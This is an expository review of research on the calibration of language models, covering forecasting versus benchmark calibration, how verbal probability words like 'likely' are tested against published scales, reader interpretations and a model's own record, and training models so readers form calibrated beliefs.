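If a model's stated probabilities match outcomes well on a set of test questions, that is evidence that they will also do so on similar questions in the same language and with the same settings. A good forecasting record is similar evidence about the model's forecasts of future events, as long as those events resemble the earlier ones in subject, how far ahead they are, and what the model could look up beforehand.

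Calibration on a question battery and calibration in forecasting are probably somewhat related, because both require a model to detect when it has little basis for an answer. But a battery mainly tests whether a model's stated probabilities reflect how reliable its memory or calculation is. A forecaster may remember everything about a bill and its sponsors correctly and still not know how often such bills fail at the last moment.

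The existing evidence for a connection between calibration on forecasts and on ordinary benchmarks comes from training a model to forecast. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trained a small model on about 50,000 forecasting questions drawn from news stories, and the model's calibration also improved on several ordinary benchmarks. This doesn't show that training on benchmarks improves forecasts, or that the model with the best score on a benchmark will be the best calibrated about the future.

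The other studies suggest that good calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Claude Opus 4.6 shared first place in *ConfidenceBench* but had the worst score of the four Claude models on Polymarket questions. This is weak evidence, because the differences between the four were small and both scores depend on knowledge as well as calibration. Models from the same two companies were overconfident about their own programming work in 2025 and, if anything, underconfident about football in 2026. The effect of Wang and colleagues' training on mathematics carried over only partly to other questions with known answers, which are much more like mathematics than predicting a legislative vote is.

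Someone who asks about our bill in March can therefore use the model's results on a battery of questions to decide how far to trust its stated 95% confidence that the bill has cleared committee. For the 70% chance that the bill becomes law by December, the relevant evidence would be the model's record of forecasting other bills months ahead with the same access to news.

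## How words such as "likely" can be tested

A model may answer with a word instead of a number, such as "The bill is likely to become law." We can measure what share of the claims it called likely were true, but to test its calibration we also need to tie "likely" to a number or a range. Suppose 72% of those claims were true. The model was calibrated if "likely" means about 72%, overconfident if it means 85% and underconfident if it means 55%.

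There are three main ways to assign a probability to a word such as "likely" so that it can be tested. A published scale can define the word in advance, readers can report the number they take it to mean, or we can use the share of the speaker's own "likely" claims that come true.

### Published scales

Sherman Kent, who led the office that wrote the US government's intelligence estimates, wanted analysts to use a few expressions of probability consistently. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) describes an officer briefing others on aerial photographs. The officer says that a runway is 10,000 feet long, that the site is "almost certainly a military airfield", and that it is "possible" the country will add it to its system of strategic bases. The length is a measurement, but the other two statements are judgements, and listeners need to know how strong those judgements are.

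In 1951 Kent's office called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility", and he later found that the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase had in mind odds ranging from 20% to 80%. He proposed a scale on which "almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12. According to the CIA's introduction to his essay, his efforts to quantify these judgements did not prevail. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported a survey in which analysts generally agreed on what "probable" and a few equivalents meant but disagreed a lot about other expressions.

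The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, has had more success with a scale from a 2010 guidance note by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues. Dawid reports that "likely" on this scale means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "extremely likely" at least 95% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. According to a Canadian report that uses the same scale, the categories have "fuzzy boundaries" (changingclimate.ca, *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*).

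These ranges overlap, so a claim with a probability of 97% is likely, very likely and extremely likely. If every claim an author called "likely" came true, the record would still fit the scale. A reader can therefore use the scale to detect exaggeration but not excessive caution, unless authors must always use the strongest term that applies.

A range can also hide errors, as a wide bin can. If half of an author's "likely" claims had a probability of 100% and the other half 44%, about 72% would come true, which is within the scale's range for "likely".

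Many of the panel's own claims are hard to test. The examples in the R Street Institute's *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty is Vital to Improve Climate Literacy* (2021) include the claim that the world's land and oceans are "very unlikely" to start releasing more carbon than they absorb by 2100. Another, which can't be settled by waiting for a future date, is that human activity "likely" caused the increase in precipitation over land since 1950.

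### What readers understand

Most speakers don't follow a published scale, and most readers wouldn't know the scale if they did. We could instead take a word to mean what readers think it means. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined earlier studies of people into a table of 115 expressions. On average, people took "likely" to mean 65.5% and "very likely" to mean 85.3%.

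Individual answers vary widely around these averages. In Beyth-Marom's 1982 study, one of the studies Duan and colleagues used, about a quarter of the readers thought "likely" meant 55% or less, and about a quarter thought it meant 85% or more.

"Possible" is even less clear. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes Mosteller and Youtz's review of 20 studies, in which people split into two groups, one putting "possible" near zero and the other near 50%.

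The number people attach to a word such as "likely" also depends on the subject. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people give the same word a higher number when the event is common and, if two events are equally common, a higher number for the one with more severe consequences. A reader might therefore think that a "likely" side effect is more probable if it is dangerous. To test a speaker by what readers understand, we have to specify the readers and the subject.

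### The speaker's own record

The remaining method ignores readers and looks at how the speaker uses the word. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, define the confidence that a word w expresses as

value of w = (true answers marked w) / (all answers marked w)

A speaker's use of "likely" is calibrated if the share of their "likely" claims that are true equals the probability the word stands for. If that probability was calculated from the same claims, the two numbers are always equal, so the speaker can't fail the test. For example, someone whose "likely" claims came true only 20% of the time would count as perfectly calibrated, because "likely" would be taken to mean 20% when they say it.

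The method is a test only if we take the value of "likely" from one set of claims and check it on another. Even then, it tests only whether a speaker's "likely" claims keep coming true at the same rate, whatever that rate is. A consistent rate can still be useful, because a listener who knows it can translate the word into a number. But a speaker who calls every claim likely will also pass as long as the questions stay equally hard.

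Liu and colleagues ran this test on seven models and seven sets of questions. The average calibration error was about 8 percentage points when they took the values from one part of a set and checked them on another part. It rose to about 18 points when they checked the values on a different set, slightly worse than the 17 points they found when they asked the models for numbers.

The share of answers that were right when a model used a given word tended to rise and fall with the model's accuracy on the whole set, with an average correlation of 0.76. So a user who learns how often a model is right when it says "fairly certain" about school mathematics can't assume that it will be right as often when it says so about law.

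### One record under three definitions

Suppose a speaker marks 100 answers "likely" and 72 of them are true. The table shows how the judgment of the speaker's calibration depends on what "likely" means.

| What sets the meaning | Meaning of "likely" | Verdict on 72 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate panel's scale | At least 66% | Calibrated |
| Average reader in Duan and colleagues' table | 65.5% | Underconfident by 6.5 points, which could be luck |
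| Reader who takes it to mean 55% | 55% | Underconfident by 17 points |
| Reader who takes it to mean 85% | 85% | Overconfident by 13 points |
| Speaker's own record | 72% | Calibrated by definition |

The speaker narrowly passes on the panel's scale. The result is only 1.3 standard errors above 66%, so the speaker's long-run share could well be below 66%.

The record is also close to what the average reader expects, but it misleads many individual readers. The gaps of 17 and 13 points are each more than three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. If readers vary as much as Beyth-Marom's did, the speaker's record differs from what about half of them expect by at least 13 points.

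If the speaker's own record sets the probability that "likely" stands for, the speaker would have been perfectly calibrated even if only 40 answers had been true. The next 100 "likely" answers would provide a test. If fewer than about 59 or more than about 85 of them were true, that would be good evidence that the speaker doesn't use the word consistently.

### The numbers models attach to words

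Some researchers have imposed a scale on models. In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) counted "very certain" as 1.0, "fairly certain" as 0.8, "moderately certain" as 0.6 and so on, and compared these scores with token probabilities. The exact numbers mattered little because the comparison used only their order. Discrimination also depends only on order, which makes it easier to test than calibration. We can check whether "very likely" claims come true more often than "likely" ones without assigning a number to either term.

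Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions stands for, and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's figures for people. The models' answers put the expressions in the same order as people's do, and were almost exactly 0%, 50% and 100% for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most of the other expressions, the models' answers were higher than people's. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for models and 37% for people.

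The numbers people give for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 on average, while the models' numbers add up to about 96. If a model writes that side effects are "unlikely", a patient may therefore imagine a lower risk than the model would assign to the word. Petridis and colleagues found weak evidence that the difference between models and people is larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones.

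They also tested whether each model's numbers and words were consistent. They gave a model a number, asked for a word that describes it, and then asked in a separate query what number that word represents. The second number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, and almost 28 for Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B would have done better by answering 50 every time, which gives an average error of about 25.

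These results concern words on their own. Petridis and colleagues cite an experiment by Belém and colleagues in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it accompanied a statement the models treated as true. People did this too, but much less.

A model can also define a word sensibly and then use it differently. In Petridis and colleagues' test, GPT-4o ranked the expressions as people do. Duan and colleagues studied how GPT-4o used such expressions when answering science questions, and calculated the probability for each expression that best fit whether the answers were right. The results were 71% for "I think", 35.5% for "very likely" and 0% for "likely".

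The exact figures are doubtful. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all got the same value, and a value of exactly zero for "likely" suggests that GPT-4o used the word very few times. But a similar problem appeared on a set of school mathematics questions. When Duan and colleagues scored GPT-4o's expressions with the numbers that people attach to them, a right answer got a higher score than a wrong one only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. Values fitted to the model's own answers raised this to about 60%.

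In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether 13 newer models use each expression at a steady level of confidence. They measured confidence by how many of a model's other answers to the same question were compatible with the answer it had written, which measures consistency, not accuracy. For GPT-5, the typical confidence behind an expression was off by 11 points on new questions from the same task and by 26 points on other tasks.

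Most models seemed to rank the expressions in a similar order across tasks. Part of this similarity came from sentences with no expression of doubt, which Liu and Cohan had counted as a separate category. When they left these sentences out, the average rank correlation between tasks for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39.

### What readers take from a model's answer

Readers use more than one word to judge whether an answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the confidence in models' token probabilities with the confidence people took from the models' explanations. The 301 participants saw questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

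When readers saw the models' usual explanations, their estimates were much worse calibrated than the token probabilities, and they usually overestimated the accuracy of multiple-choice answers. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The token probability was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time, compared with 59% to 60% for the readers' estimates.

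Some of the overestimation may come from the questions, which the researchers chose to cover a wide range of model confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so someone who expected the models to do as well as usual could have overestimated them even after understanding every word correctly. The choice of questions wouldn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

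In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose in that order. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help readers recognize right answers.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the token probability, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. Readers' estimates in these cases were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This simulates what a model with matched wording might achieve, since no group of readers saw only matched explanations. The models are also old now, so the size of the gap may have changed. The effect of length depends more on readers than on the model, so it may well have lasted.

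### Training a model on its readers' forecasts

If we care about the probability readers take from a text, we can train a model on that directly. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model *linguistically calibrated* for a reader if the probabilities the reader forms from its text are calibrated.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages. In the first stage, they had it write several paragraphs on the same topic, and another model summarized these with statements of confidence. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band as the answer and 5% named another, the summary would give the first band a much higher probability. They then trained Llama to write in the style of the summaries.

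In the second stage, the model wrote a paragraph, a reader used it to give probabilities for the possible answers to a related question, and the model received the reward

ln(probability the reader gave to the right answer)

This is a proper scoring rule, so the model gets the highest expected reward by conveying its uncertainty. Suppose that there are two possible answers and that the model's preferred answer is right 60% of the time. The expected reward is −0.67 if the paragraph leads the reader to give that answer a probability of 60%, and −1.23 if it leads the reader to give it 95%. Everything in the paragraph that affects the reader's forecast also affects the reward, so a long explanation that made a doubtful answer too convincing would lower the reward too.

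Band and colleagues used a model as the reader during training, because human readers would have been too slow and expensive, and brought in people for the final tests. People who read paragraphs from the model trained this way made much better calibrated forecasts than people who read paragraphs from a version trained only to be accurate, and the answers were at least as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions in tests with simulated readers, and to biographies, where another model judged the confidence of each claim.

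These results are limited evidence about words such as "likely", because the trained model often wrote numbers, for example that it had "75% confidence" in a claim about a racing car designer's career. Readers have much less room to disagree about what a number means. No training could make "likely" right both for a reader who takes it to mean 55% and for one who takes it to mean 85%.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) account for this disagreement by describing an expression with a beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities that different readers might take from the expression. The curve has two parameters, α and β. Its average is α / (α + β), and a larger sum α + β means that readers agree more. With α = 18 and β = 7, the average is 72% and most readers are fairly close to it. With α = 1.8 and β = 0.7, the average is the same but readers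 disagree widely.

Their system estimates how confident an answer sounds and corrects the average by Platt scaling. It then finds the expressions whose curves are closest to the corrected one and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. This reduced calibration error by up to 58%. But Yeh and colleagues also used language models in place of human readers to measure how confident each expression sounds. If those models give the expressions higher numbers than people do, as Petridis and colleagues' models did, people will read the rewritten answers as less certain than they were meant to sound.
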